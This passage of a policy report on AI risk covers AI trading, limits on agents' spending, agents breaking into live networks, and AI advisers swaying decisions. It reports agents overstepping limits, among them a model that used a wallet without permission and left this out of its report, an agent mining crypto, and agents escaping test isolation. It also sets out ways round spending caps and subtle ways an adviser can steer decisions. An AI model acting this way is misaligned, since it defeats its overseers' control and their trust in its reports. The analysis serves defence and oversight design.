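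In November, the Financial Policy Committee judged that AI agents still had a limited role in the most important financial functions, but wanted safeguards to develop as agents gain authority. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) also reports an October survey of UK financial firms. About 80% of respondents to the full survey used agents to support human-controlled decisions, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. The figures cover many uses besides trading, including payments, where agents that control money raise separate problems.

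The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, has set out 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, including management oversight, testing and incident management. These mostly concern how each firm runs its own AI, so they would not by themselves stop many well-run firms from selling at the same time.

In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund urged regulators and exchanges to consider whether AI trading required new or modified circuit breakers. It also found that AI-driven investment funds typically replaced their holdings about once a month, while comparable actively managed funds took more than a year.

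### Could a market failure be a catastrophe?

A trading failure could count as catastrophic under the loosest definition in the Delphi survey, a financial loss of at least $100 billion. It would be much harder for one to cause millions of deaths or severely disrupt the global order. The Flash Crash briefly erased almost $1 trillion, but Kirilenko and colleagues think such events probably do little to impair markets' ability to allocate resources and risk. On 19 October 1987, US shares fell by more than 20%, partly because computer programs sold futures as prices dropped, but no recession followed.

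The 2008 financial crisis did far more lasting damage because banks had lost money on bad loans and became reluctant to lend. A trading halt could not have made them solvent. The Bank of England estimated in July 2026 that a sharp fall in AI companies' shares could reduce UK GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). That would pose a serious risk of recession, but the scenario is a fall in overvalued shares, which could happen without AI doing the trading.

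Automated selling would be most dangerous if it affected investors who had borrowed heavily. They might have to sell as prices fell, which would push prices down further and pass losses to the banks that lent to them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns of this kind of spiral among hedge funds, and of several weaknesses causing trouble at once. A trading halt gives people time to find a faulty algorithm or arrange emergency lending, but it does not reduce debts, and it can stop a fund from raising the cash it owes. A government trying to prevent a catastrophe would therefore probably gain more from limiting how much large investors can borrow than from tightening price bands.

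## Restricting AI agents' control of money and accounts

An AI agent with a budget can rent computers, hire people and pay for advertising, so its control of money affects what it can do in other areas. Trading limits protect a market from bad orders, and spending limits can also keep an agent from accumulating its own resources.

### Why most goals make money useful

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". For example, a system for curing a disease and one for winning at chess could both do better with more computing power. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point about matter and energy, which can serve almost any goal.

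Money is especially useful because an agent can exchange it for most other resources. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents can already hire people for physical tasks through the platform RentaHuman, and that some suppliers of AI models and cloud computing accept cryptocurrency.

An agent with no funds would first have to earn money, steal it or persuade someone to hand it over. That takes time, and each step gives people a chance to notice. Suppose a misaligned agent needs five extra steps, each with an independent 20% chance of detection. The chance that someone catches it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If nobody is watching closely and the chance per step is 2%, the overall chance of detection is under 10%.

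An agent may have a reason to acquire resources and still not do so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call the earlier arguments intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and develop a mathematical version. Mathematics can show what follows if an agent plans ahead to achieve a fixed goal, but not whether training produces such agents. Some goals are also easy to satisfy, so an agent that only has to book a flight by Friday gains nothing from money beyond the fare. An agent that cares about permission may also decline to take money even when it could.

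### How an agent can pay for things in late 2026

| Arrangement | How the agent pays | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated card or prepaid wallet | From a card or balance that its owner sets aside | The owner or the card issuer |
| Payment protocol | By showing proof that the owner approved the purchase | The owner or the payment provider |
| Company account | Through the company's payment software | Finance staff or the bank |
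| Self-held cryptocurrency wallet | By signing with a secret key | Sometimes the issuer of the currency, otherwise perhaps nobody |

Delegated accounts keep the agent away from the owner's main account. Navoka, an agent from the payments company Wirex, has its own bank account number, debit card and cryptocurrency wallets (The Paypers, *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent*). India's Cashfree offers a prepaid wallet that agents can so far use only to pay bills (Kawale, 2026, *Cashfree launches wallet that lets AI agents make payments for users*).

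Payment protocols give merchants evidence that a person authorised a purchase. With AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, the agent's owner first signs an open mandate, which might allow up to $200 for running shoes this week. When the agent finds a pair, closed mandates tie the authorisation to that purchase and include a digital fingerprint of the checkout, so any change to the order can be detected. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that the signature on these mandates can come from the owner's credential or from a key held by a trusted agent provider. If the provider holds the key, the strength of the evidence depends on how trustworthy the provider is.

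Another protocol, x402, builds payment into an ordinary web request. A website replies to the agent with a price, the agent returns a signed payment, and a third party checks it and submits it to a blockchain. MPost's *Circle Introduces Agent Stack, Building Financial Layer For AI Agents* reports that x402 handled $24.24 million in the 30 days to 29 April 2026, or about $295 million a year at that rate. This is tiny compared with card payments.

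PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents should be allowed to draw on company funds but not hold money of their own. An agent can then ask the finance system to pay an invoice without holding a balance that it could move elsewhere.

Self-held wallets give the agent the most authority, because whoever has the key controls the money. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, describes its Agent Wallets as "permissionless" and says that agents can sign up for them. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that an agent's administrators can still switch off the servers it runs on. Circle can also freeze USDC, which made up nearly all the money that moved through the x402 payment protocol.

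### Where the law still requires a person

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and an AI agent has no legal identity to verify. Navoka's account may be separate from its user's personal one, but the account holder is still a person, whom the bank can question and a court can hold liable.

No legal system treats AI software as an independent legal actor, according to Qu and colleagues, so liability normally falls on developers, operators or the people who deploy an agent. In the Fortune commentary *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A person who gives an agent $500 for office supplies has not agreed to every choice it makes, but may still be held responsible for them.

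Qu and colleagues discuss giving self-funding agents a limited legal personality, so that courts could fine them or require them to carry insurance. They warn that people could use this status to escape liability for harm their agents cause. They prefer having a way to freeze or seize an agent's funds, while keeping the people who help deploy or profit from it liable. Letting agents own accounts in their own names would also remove one of the few points at which a person has to come forward.

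Companies already weaken this requirement, because a company can own an account while its director lets software make every spending decision. Opening accounts and changing who owns or controls them should therefore be reserved decisions, even in a company that automates its routine payments.

### What each control can catch

| Control | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Limits the amount per payment, day or task | Many small payments, or many agents |
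| Approved payees | Blocks payments to anyone else | An approved supplier may sell things the agent should not buy |
| Delay | Gives people time to cancel | It achieves nothing if nobody looks |
| Two approvals | Requires two people to agree | Both may rely on the agent's summary |
| Revocable credentials | Lets the owner cut off the agent | Money already sent may be gone |
| Traceable identity | Connects each payment to an owner | The named owner may be a front |

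An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth about $450,000, by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). A $1,000 cap would have prevented over 99% of that loss. In another case, an attacker manipulated one AI system into making a second one send him about $150,000 in tokens. A check on the recipient and amount could have stopped either transfer, even though the first was apparently an error and the second was misuse.

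*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested two Claude models as operators of a wallet in 20 short episodes, 12 of which contained an attempt to trick them. The models resisted many of the tricks unaided, but both proposed a deposit to a fake service, and a list of approved addresses blocked it. The models had information that they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

A cap also has to cover everything a signature permits. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) shows that a signed payment can go beyond what the owner approved unless it fixes the recipient, the total amount and the time. Cashfree's wallet comes close to this by setting a budget, a number of payments and an expiry date for each task. By contrast, InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) notes that the spending controls in Cloudflare's new wallets apply to single payments, not to sequences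 of them.

The agent must also be unable to raise its own spending limit. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with invoices that exceeded a spending limit. Nine raised the limit at least once in 20 runs, although the change was supposed to need the owner's approval. Owners should therefore give approval through a device or account that the agent cannot use.

### A thousand agents at $100 a day

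A cap of $100 a day sounds strict, but if one owner runs 1,000 agents, each with that cap, they can spend

1,000 × $100 × 365 = $36.5 million a year.

Qu and colleagues report that the AI company MiniMax says one of its models can run for about a dollar an hour. At that price, the agents' combined $100,000 a day could pay for more than 4,000 additional copies running around the clock.

Caps should therefore apply to each owner as well as each agent. A limit of $5,000 a day for the whole group would cut the total to $1.8 million a year. But enforcing that limit requires someone who can see the whole group. If the owner spreads the agents across ten payment providers and each enforces its own $5,000 cap, the agents can still spend $50,000 a day. Setting up ten companies would have much the same effect unless the providers check who ultimately controls each one.

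A per-owner cap would not help if 1,000 people each owned one agent and the same misaligned model ran them all. Each payment would look like an ordinary purchase by a different customer. A bank might still notice that all the agents were paying the same new recipient, which is a reason to monitor incoming as well as outgoing payments.

### Models in charge of a business

Several experiments have tested whether models can manage money over weeks or months. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. The study warns that the ability to acquire capital and manage resources could also be used for harm. *AutoVend* (2026) lists later simulations involving online shops, a supermarket and competing vending machines. These simulations mostly score an agent on its financial results,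 but a profitable agent may still have broken its spending rules.

In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The store lost money, partly because staff talked the model into selling goods at a loss.

In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the AI shopkeeper ran on newer models (Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) with better tools and stricter procedures. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. But the shopkeeper still could not pay for anything directly, so a person checked every purchase. The results therefore do not show what would have happened if it had controlled the money.

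Anthropic also added an AI "CEO" to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop even more per sale. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes the CEO's weaknesses partly to both agents running on the same model, which is a good reason not to count a second agent as a second approval. The shopkeeper also offered an employee a job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and backed down when someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire.

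In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold staff members' belongings without consulting their owners during the bidding. The company ran four versions of the market, but people exchanged goods in only one. All the goods and participants came from one workplace, so the project is weak evidence about how agents would deal with strangers who want to cheat them.

These models are at least a year old. Current ones would probably make more money, but it is less clear whether they would be better at staying within their authority.

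### Agents that took resources without permission

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on a test network, so it used a wallet without permission. The model's logs show that it treated the tokens' low real value as a reason to go ahead. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI found out only on 25 September, during an audit, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

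In an earlier case, ROME, an experimental agent from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency during training. Nobody had asked it to do this, and its task did not require it. A cloud firewall flagged the activity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*. The researchers called this an instrumental side effect of training by trial and error. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects it to the argument that AI systems with very different goals will all seek resources.

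Neither case shows an agent saving up money for a long-term plan. OpenAI's model took what it needed to finish one job, which is a small-scale version of the behaviour Omohundro predicted. ROME's mining is more worrying because the task did not call for it. The mining also shows a gap in payment controls, since it turns computing power into money without a customer or a bank.

### Ways around the limit

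**Earning or stealing.** A cap on an agent's own account does nothing to protect other people's accounts, which need their own security. An agent might also earn money honestly. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when

E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is its total cost, including computing, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. Suppose a freelance job pays $50 and each attempt costs the agent $2. It breaks even if it succeeds 4% of the time. In a 2025 test of complete freelance projects, a leading agent succeeded in 2.5%, so at these prices it would have lost 75 cents per attempt. An agent that succeeded 10% of the time would make $3. Clients might soon stop hiring an agent that failed nine times in ten, but the example shows that a modest improvement in reliability could turn a loss into a profit.

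An agent could have a human front man open accounts for it, either someone it pays or its developer in return for a share of the profits. Banks can ask who really controls an account, but a person with genuine documents may lie convincingly. However, any front man could talk to the police or keep the money, so an agent that needs fifty of them is more exposed than one that can open fifty wallets by itself.

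**Permissive jurisdictions.** A country that wants to attract business may let agents hold accounts with few checks. Qu and colleagues argue that control by governments and large platforms can make self-funding agents rarer but cannot rule them out. A stricter country could still check what agents buy. For example, cloud companies could verify customers who rent large amounts of computing power and look for unusual patterns in automated purchases. Small purchases spread over many suppliers would be harder to detect.

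If a company lets an agent spend $2 million a month on cloud computing, a misaligned agent could rent extra servers for its own use from an approved supplier. Every payment would look normal and fall well within the agent's cap. To detect this, the company would have to compare what it paid for with what its staff and software used, and at least one of those figures should come from a source other than the agent. The company could also require human approval for any purchase that gives the agent more computing power, new credentials or hired help, since these expand what the agent can do.

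### The cost to legitimate business

Requiring approval for every payment would defeat the purpose of many agents. If a company's agent makes 10,000 small payments a month and a proper check takes two minutes, checking them all would take 333 hours a month, or about two full-time employees. If only new payees and large amounts need approval, and these make up 2% of payments, the checks would take less than seven hours. People can realistically limit only the total of the tiny payments that software makes to other software, which can be as small as a millionth of a dollar on Circle's system.

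JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab have taken a blunter approach and are blocking unauthorised outside agents from moving customers' money, according to *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026). Breckenridge and colleagues explain that banks cannot always tell an authorised agent from a rogue one. Blocking all agents is safer in the short term, but it also stops customers from using an agent to pay their bills, and may push some of them towards wallets with weaker checks. Cards designed for agents, with spending limits and lists of approved merchants, would be a better option.

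Limits may even help the market grow. Only 23% of US consumers trust generative AI to handle their payments, according to a Visa survey that The Paypers cites. Customers may be more willing to use an agent if it can lose no more than $50.

### Barrier, delay or alarm?

Spending limits can be an effective barrier against errors and simple manipulation. An agent that can pay only three suppliers, up to a fixed total, cannot send the company's savings to a stranger, as long as it cannot change the list of suppliers or the limit.

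Restrictions on AI agents' control of money and accounts mainly delay a capable misaligned agent, which could earn or steal money, or recruit someone to hold it. The delay will shrink as agents get better at each of these. It may already be short in a country where agents can open wallets freely and buy computing power with them.

The delay is much more useful if somebody uses it to find out what the agent is doing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes looking for publicly visible signs that an agent has escaped its developer's control, and includes a scenario in which an escaped agent funds extra computing through cryptocurrency accounts. But detection can fail even inside a developer's own systems, where ROME set off an alarm and OpenAI's model did not.

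The most an agent can spend undetected is roughly its daily cap multiplied by the number of days until detection. OpenAI took 91 days to find the unauthorised payment. In that time, the thousand agents with separate daily caps of $100 could spend $9.1 million. A shared cap of $5,000 a day would reduce this to $455,000, and also checking the accounts every two days would reduce it to $10,000.

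## Stopping an AI from taking access it was not given

A rule that forbids an AI from switching power lines will not stop an AI that breaks into the control room's computers, or a person who uses an AI to break in. In 2026, AI agents broke into live company networks, in several cases without anyone telling them to. Preventing this requires protections that work whether or not the AI obeys, most of which predate AI.

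Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, make a military version of the objection. They expect states to build agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves, and to aim them at electricity, fuel and water because threatening these gives a state leverage. Unlike a rogue drone, such an agent would not run out of fuel or ammunition, and it could copy itself. In 2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. Dubber and Lazar thought existing systems were weakest at deciding what to do once inside a network, but systems have since improved at this.

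### Break-ins on live systems

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face by agents in an OpenAI security evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

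The evaluation asked agents to break into software, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for it. But the agents were supposed to work without internet access, and nobody had asked them to attack another company. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but continued anyway. The difficulty of the tasks also seems to have mattered. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

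The agents' isolation had a gap from the start, because OpenAI let them use a shared service for installing software that had its own internet connection. Agents first used it to get online on 26 May. An internal team saw some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant that activity was. OpenAI had rebuilt the service by 8 July, and the agents were back online that day. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the wider operation came on 19 July, 54 days after agents first got online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed.

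Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The account of the earlier weeks therefore depends mostly on OpenAI.

The incident led Anthropic to check its own evaluations. It found three cases where its models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered real organisations' systems, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026). Meta also reported possible rogue behaviour. All three companies had worked with the same start-up, which may have left the test environment connected to the internet by accident.

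Agents run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also took 19 actions outside their permitted scope, against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs in late July (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*). Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards off. These were permissive security tests with open internet access, so the 8% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

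Criminals and spies can also use agents deliberately. In November, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, including two of the three against operators of critical infrastructure, but The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports no major disruption. This is not a reliable success rate, because companies reported the attacks voluntarily and some may have repelled an attack without noticing it. The Swiss agency described compromised IT systems, which does not show that an agent could operate a pump or a circuit breaker.

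### Break-ins on simulated networks

AISI and others also test models on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and on isolated equipment.

| Test | What it imitates | Result | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A company network | Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts | No defenders; the model starts with access |
| Cooling Tower | A network with industrial controls | Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts | No defenders; the model starts with access |
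| Zero Energy | A well-protected company network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run | Safeguards off; automated defences only |
| Booz Allen's testbed | A factory, with real controllers | Models met all eight objectives | Isolated laboratory; a person approved physical actions |

An earlier version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April, though AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even 30% would be high for an attacker who can keep trying, since five independent attempts would give about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of at least one success. On a defended network, though, each failed attempt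 would also give someone a chance to notice.

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range so far, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in comments quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a bigger budget or human help could improve them. But nobody was defending the network, some Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake let the models skip part of the intended route. The results are therefore a floor only for that setting, and may overstate how well the models would do against a company with a good security team.

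The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks unaided. Other tests also show limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed more than 60% of them.

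These results matter even though the safeguards were off, because the NCSC expects models with comparable hacking skills to become available with open weights in 2027. Anyone could then download them and remove the safeguards.

The factory test, by the consulting firm Booz Allen, is the most relevant to critical systems. In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. It also found a piece of control software with standing connections to 14 devices, so one break-in reached them all. Firewalls and other security tools slowed the models, but the models often found a way around them. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) adds that in one run a local setting blocked a remote command to start a motor. Attackers have recently disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing some flooding,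 but nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

### Protections that do not depend on the AI

Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that people do not need to outsmart a very capable AI if they build systems around physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get past. He draws on RAND research into forcing such an AI to use methods with a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuading a person.

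| Protection | What it blocks | What it costs | How it erodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way data link | Commands from the outside network | No remote repairs through the link | A supplier gets a return connection |
| Physical separation | Any direct network attack | Staff must carry data and updates in | USB drives, laptops, forgotten modems |
| Hard-wired interlock | A specific dangerous action, whoever orders it | False stops; rewiring for every change | Bypasses stay in place; software replaces the wiring |
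| Key turned by hand | Changes while nobody is present | A site visit for each change | Staff leave the key in the open position |
| Manual operation | Dependence on compromised software | Extra staff, training and equipment | Skilled people leave; new equipment has no manual controls |

A true one-way link can be an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other, so no signal can come back. A firewall that blocks incoming traffic does a similar job, but an intruder may be able to change its settings. The hardware version is safer but less convenient. If data is lost, the receiver cannot request it again. When a turbine fails at night, the manufacturer's engineer cannot log in through the link, so managers may approve a second connection that is meant to be temporary but stays for years.

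Physical separation can fail even without a permanent connection. The control network at Natanz was not connected to the internet, but a USB drive probably carried the Stuxnet worm in. A plant that separates its networks also gets security updates later, so an intruder who crosses the gap may find weaknesses that have not yet been fixed. Inspectors need to look for wireless equipment and suppliers' modems on site, since the official network diagram may omit them.

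**Interlocks** physically prevent a particular action. For example, a pressure switch can cut power to a pump before a pipe bursts, and no message to the pump's controller will restore it. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software for this kind of protection, and it gave at least six people massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had some of the same faulty software, but separate protective circuits kept it from harming patients. An interlock cannot protect against a hazard that its designers did not foresee, and one that often stops equipment needlessly gives staff a reason to bypass it.

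Some industrial safety controllers have a key switch that must be in the "program" position before anyone can change their software. A metal key is harder to steal over a network than a password, but the switch only protects the controller if staff turn it back afterward. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, where staff had left the key in the "program" position. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which revealed the intrusion. An alarm that sounds whenever the key stays in that position for more than an hour would be a cheap improvement.

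Manual operation works only at the speed and scale that people can manage. Suppose a power company has 200 substations and 20 crews, and each visit takes 90 minutes including travel. The crews could reach every substation in 15 hours. If the company cuts its crews to ten because software now does their routine work, the same job takes 30 hours, and nothing in the company's AI policy would reflect the change.

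### Why granted authority still matters

A company has reason to withhold access from an AI even if the AI could break in, because breaking in takes time, can fail and may set off an alarm, while an AI with switching rights can open a breaker with one ordinary command. Even the attack at Hugging Face began with access that OpenAI had granted to a service its agents could use.

Giving an AI authority also makes misuse harder to detect. Suppose an AI sends 500 legitimate commands a day to a power grid, and an intruder uses its account to send ten harmful ones in a year. A monitor catches 90% of harmful commands and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. Over the year, the monitor would raise nine real alarms and 1,825 false ones, so about one alarm in 200 would be real. If the AI had no right to send commands, the monitor could flag every attempt, and staff would know that each one meant either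 an intrusion or a serious fault.

Italy's cyber incident response team has seen attacks by AI agents in which each action looks like normal traffic, so defenders have to judge it from its context. AISI has warned that harm may come from agents in a "privileged-access setting" that go beyond their authorised scope, as well as from people who misuse public models (UKTN, 2026). Removing privileges that an agent does not need is one of the simpler responses, and it makes the remaining ones easier to monitor.

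### Running without the AI

NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in. Its British counterpart wants organisations to be able to isolate and recover compromised systems while keeping critical services running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. That ability matters even more when the compromised system is an AI that helps run the service.

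A company should switch off a suspect AI if the expected damage from leaving it on exceeds the cost of switching it off. If a is the chance that the AI is compromised, D the damage that switching it off would prevent, and S the cost of doing without it, the condition is

a · D > S, or a > S/D.

Suppose D is $100 million. If the company would have to cut off its customers, at a cost of $40 million, it should wait until it is more than 40% sure that something is wrong. If it can run the service by hand for $2 million, it needs to be only 2% sure. A working fallback therefore lets people act on weak early signs, like those that OpenAI's staff saw in May. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument about countries, saying that leaders are more likely to order an emergency shutdown of networks or power if they expect people to get through it safely.

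In May 2021, ransomware hit the accounting and billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest pipeline for refined oil products in the United States. The company shut the pipeline down, and fuel deliveries to the East Coast stopped for days. Small Wars Journal suggests a key lapse may have been inadequate planning for shutting down and restarting by hand. It recommends the US military's practice of having primary, alternate, contingency and emergency methods for every essential task. A grid operator might fall back from an AI scheduler to conventional software, then to a schedule prepared in advance, and finally to phone calls to power stations. These methods should not all depend on the same network or login system.

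Switching an AI off also does not remove an intruder. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies on other devices, so lifting the emergency measures too early would bring back the original threat. Investigators may need weeks to check backups, replace credentials and search for copies. A company that can run by hand for only two days will be under pressure to reconnect before they have finished.

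## Checking influence that needs no formal authority

An AI with no budget, network access or right to operate switches can still determine what happens to a power grid or an army if the people in charge act on its advice. Its influence depends largely on what those people know from other sources. Economists modelled a version of this problem for human organisations in the 1990s, and the model applies quite well to AI advisers.

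### A model of who really decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from "real authority", which is effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss chooses among several projects, at least one of which would be very bad for her. She and a subordinate both investigate. If she learns what each project is worth, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate learns this, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because she might do worse by choosing blindly. If neither learns anything, they undertake no project.

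If an AI adviser replaces the subordinate, E is the chance that the decider is independently informed and e is the chance that the AI is.

| Outcome | Probability | With E = 0.2 and e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The decider makes her own choice | E | 20% |
| The AI's preferred option goes through | (1 − E) · e | 72% |
| Nothing happens | (1 − E) · (1 − e) | 8% |

The decider could overrule the AI every time, yet its preference prevails in 72% of cases.

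Whether this is harmful depends on how closely the AI's interests match the decider's. Let α be the probability that the AI's preferred option is also the best one for her. The probability that she approves an option she would have rejected had she known more is then (1 − E) · e · (1 − α), which is 3.6% if α is 0.95 and 36% if α is 0.5.

In the basic model, even the adviser with an α of 0.5 is worth having, because its bad proposals gain the decider nothing but also cost her nothing. That is a poor description of a missile launch. Suppose that the right option is worth 1 and a wrong one costs L. Accepting advice she cannot check then beats doing nothing only if

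α > (1 − α) · L, or α > L / (1 + L).

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, α has to exceed 50%. If the harm is 999 times as large as the good, α has to exceed 99.9%. A decider who cannot be that sure of her adviser should do nothing, if doing nothing is safe.

The decider also chooses how hard to investigate, and she has less reason to investigate when her adviser is better. Aghion and Tirole show that the benefit of a little more checking is proportional to 1 − α · e, where α is the probability that the adviser's preferred option is also best for her and e is the probability that the adviser is well informed. If α is 0.9 and e rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that benefit falls by about two-thirds, from 0.55 to 0.19. Checking less is sensible if α really is 0.9. But a misaligned AI that has behaved well so far would look just as trustworthy, so people would check it less too.

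Athey, Bryan and Gans find a similar tension in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an organisation that needs its staff to keep learning about their decisions is more likely to leave the decision with a person and to invest less in the AI's reliability. Few grid companies would deliberately buy a less reliable AI, but they could have staff make some decisions without it.

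### Six ways to steer a decision

Suppose a heatwave forces a grid company to cut 400 MW of demand by 6 pm, and a supervisor asks an AI for a plan. A flaw in the AI's training makes it favour plans that spare one large data centre.

| Mechanism | What happens | What an auditor would find in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The AI argues at length that the data centre is essential | The argument |
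| Choice of options | It offers three plans, none of which cuts off the data centre | Three reasonable plans |
| Filtering | It leaves out that the data centre has backup generators | Only true statements |
| Timing | It sends the plan at 5.55 pm | A plan that met the deadline |
| Dependence | Nobody at the company can still draw up a plan by hand | A routine approval |
| One model, many officials | Five neighbouring companies get similar advice | Nothing unusual at any one company |

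Persuasion is the easiest form of influence to detect because it leaves an argument that someone can dispute. The other forms can work even on a supervisor who is hard to persuade, and a fact-checker might find nothing wrong.

An AI can strongly influence a decision by filtering information, even if everything it passes on is true. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival's warship is preparing to attack. Ten independent reports come in, each of which is right 70% of the time. Five point to an attack and five point against one, so together they should leave the officer's estimate at 50%. But the AI passes on four of the reports that point to an attack and only one that points against it. An officer who doesn't know about the other five reports should then put the odds of an attack at (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1, which is a probability of about 93%.

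In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser whose interests differ enough from the decision-maker's gains by withholding information that would help her investigate, because it would also help her overrule the adviser. They also show that a decision-maker with little time tends to approve a proposal after only a quick look. An adviser with a proposal she would dislike may therefore gain by submitting it late, so a late proposal deserves extra suspicion.

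Adding officials helps only if they get their information independently. If three people must all agree, and each has a separate 20% chance of being informed, nobody is in a position to object to the AI's option in 0.8³ × 0.9, or 46%, of cases. If all three know only what the same AI has told them, the figure is still 72%.

There is some evidence that consulting the same AI model makes people's decisions more alike. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants worked through choices in 30 areas. The AI tended to flatter them and agree with their first inclination, but chatting with it still pulled their choices closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. This reduced polarisation, which may often be good, but the same convergence among grid operators could lead them all to make the same mistake at the same time.

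None of these mechanisms requires the AI to have a plan. Automation bias can make people accept errors from a system that has no aims. Misalignment makes this worse because the errors all favour the same outcome, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

### How persuasive AI is

The largest comparison with skilled people comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

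| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
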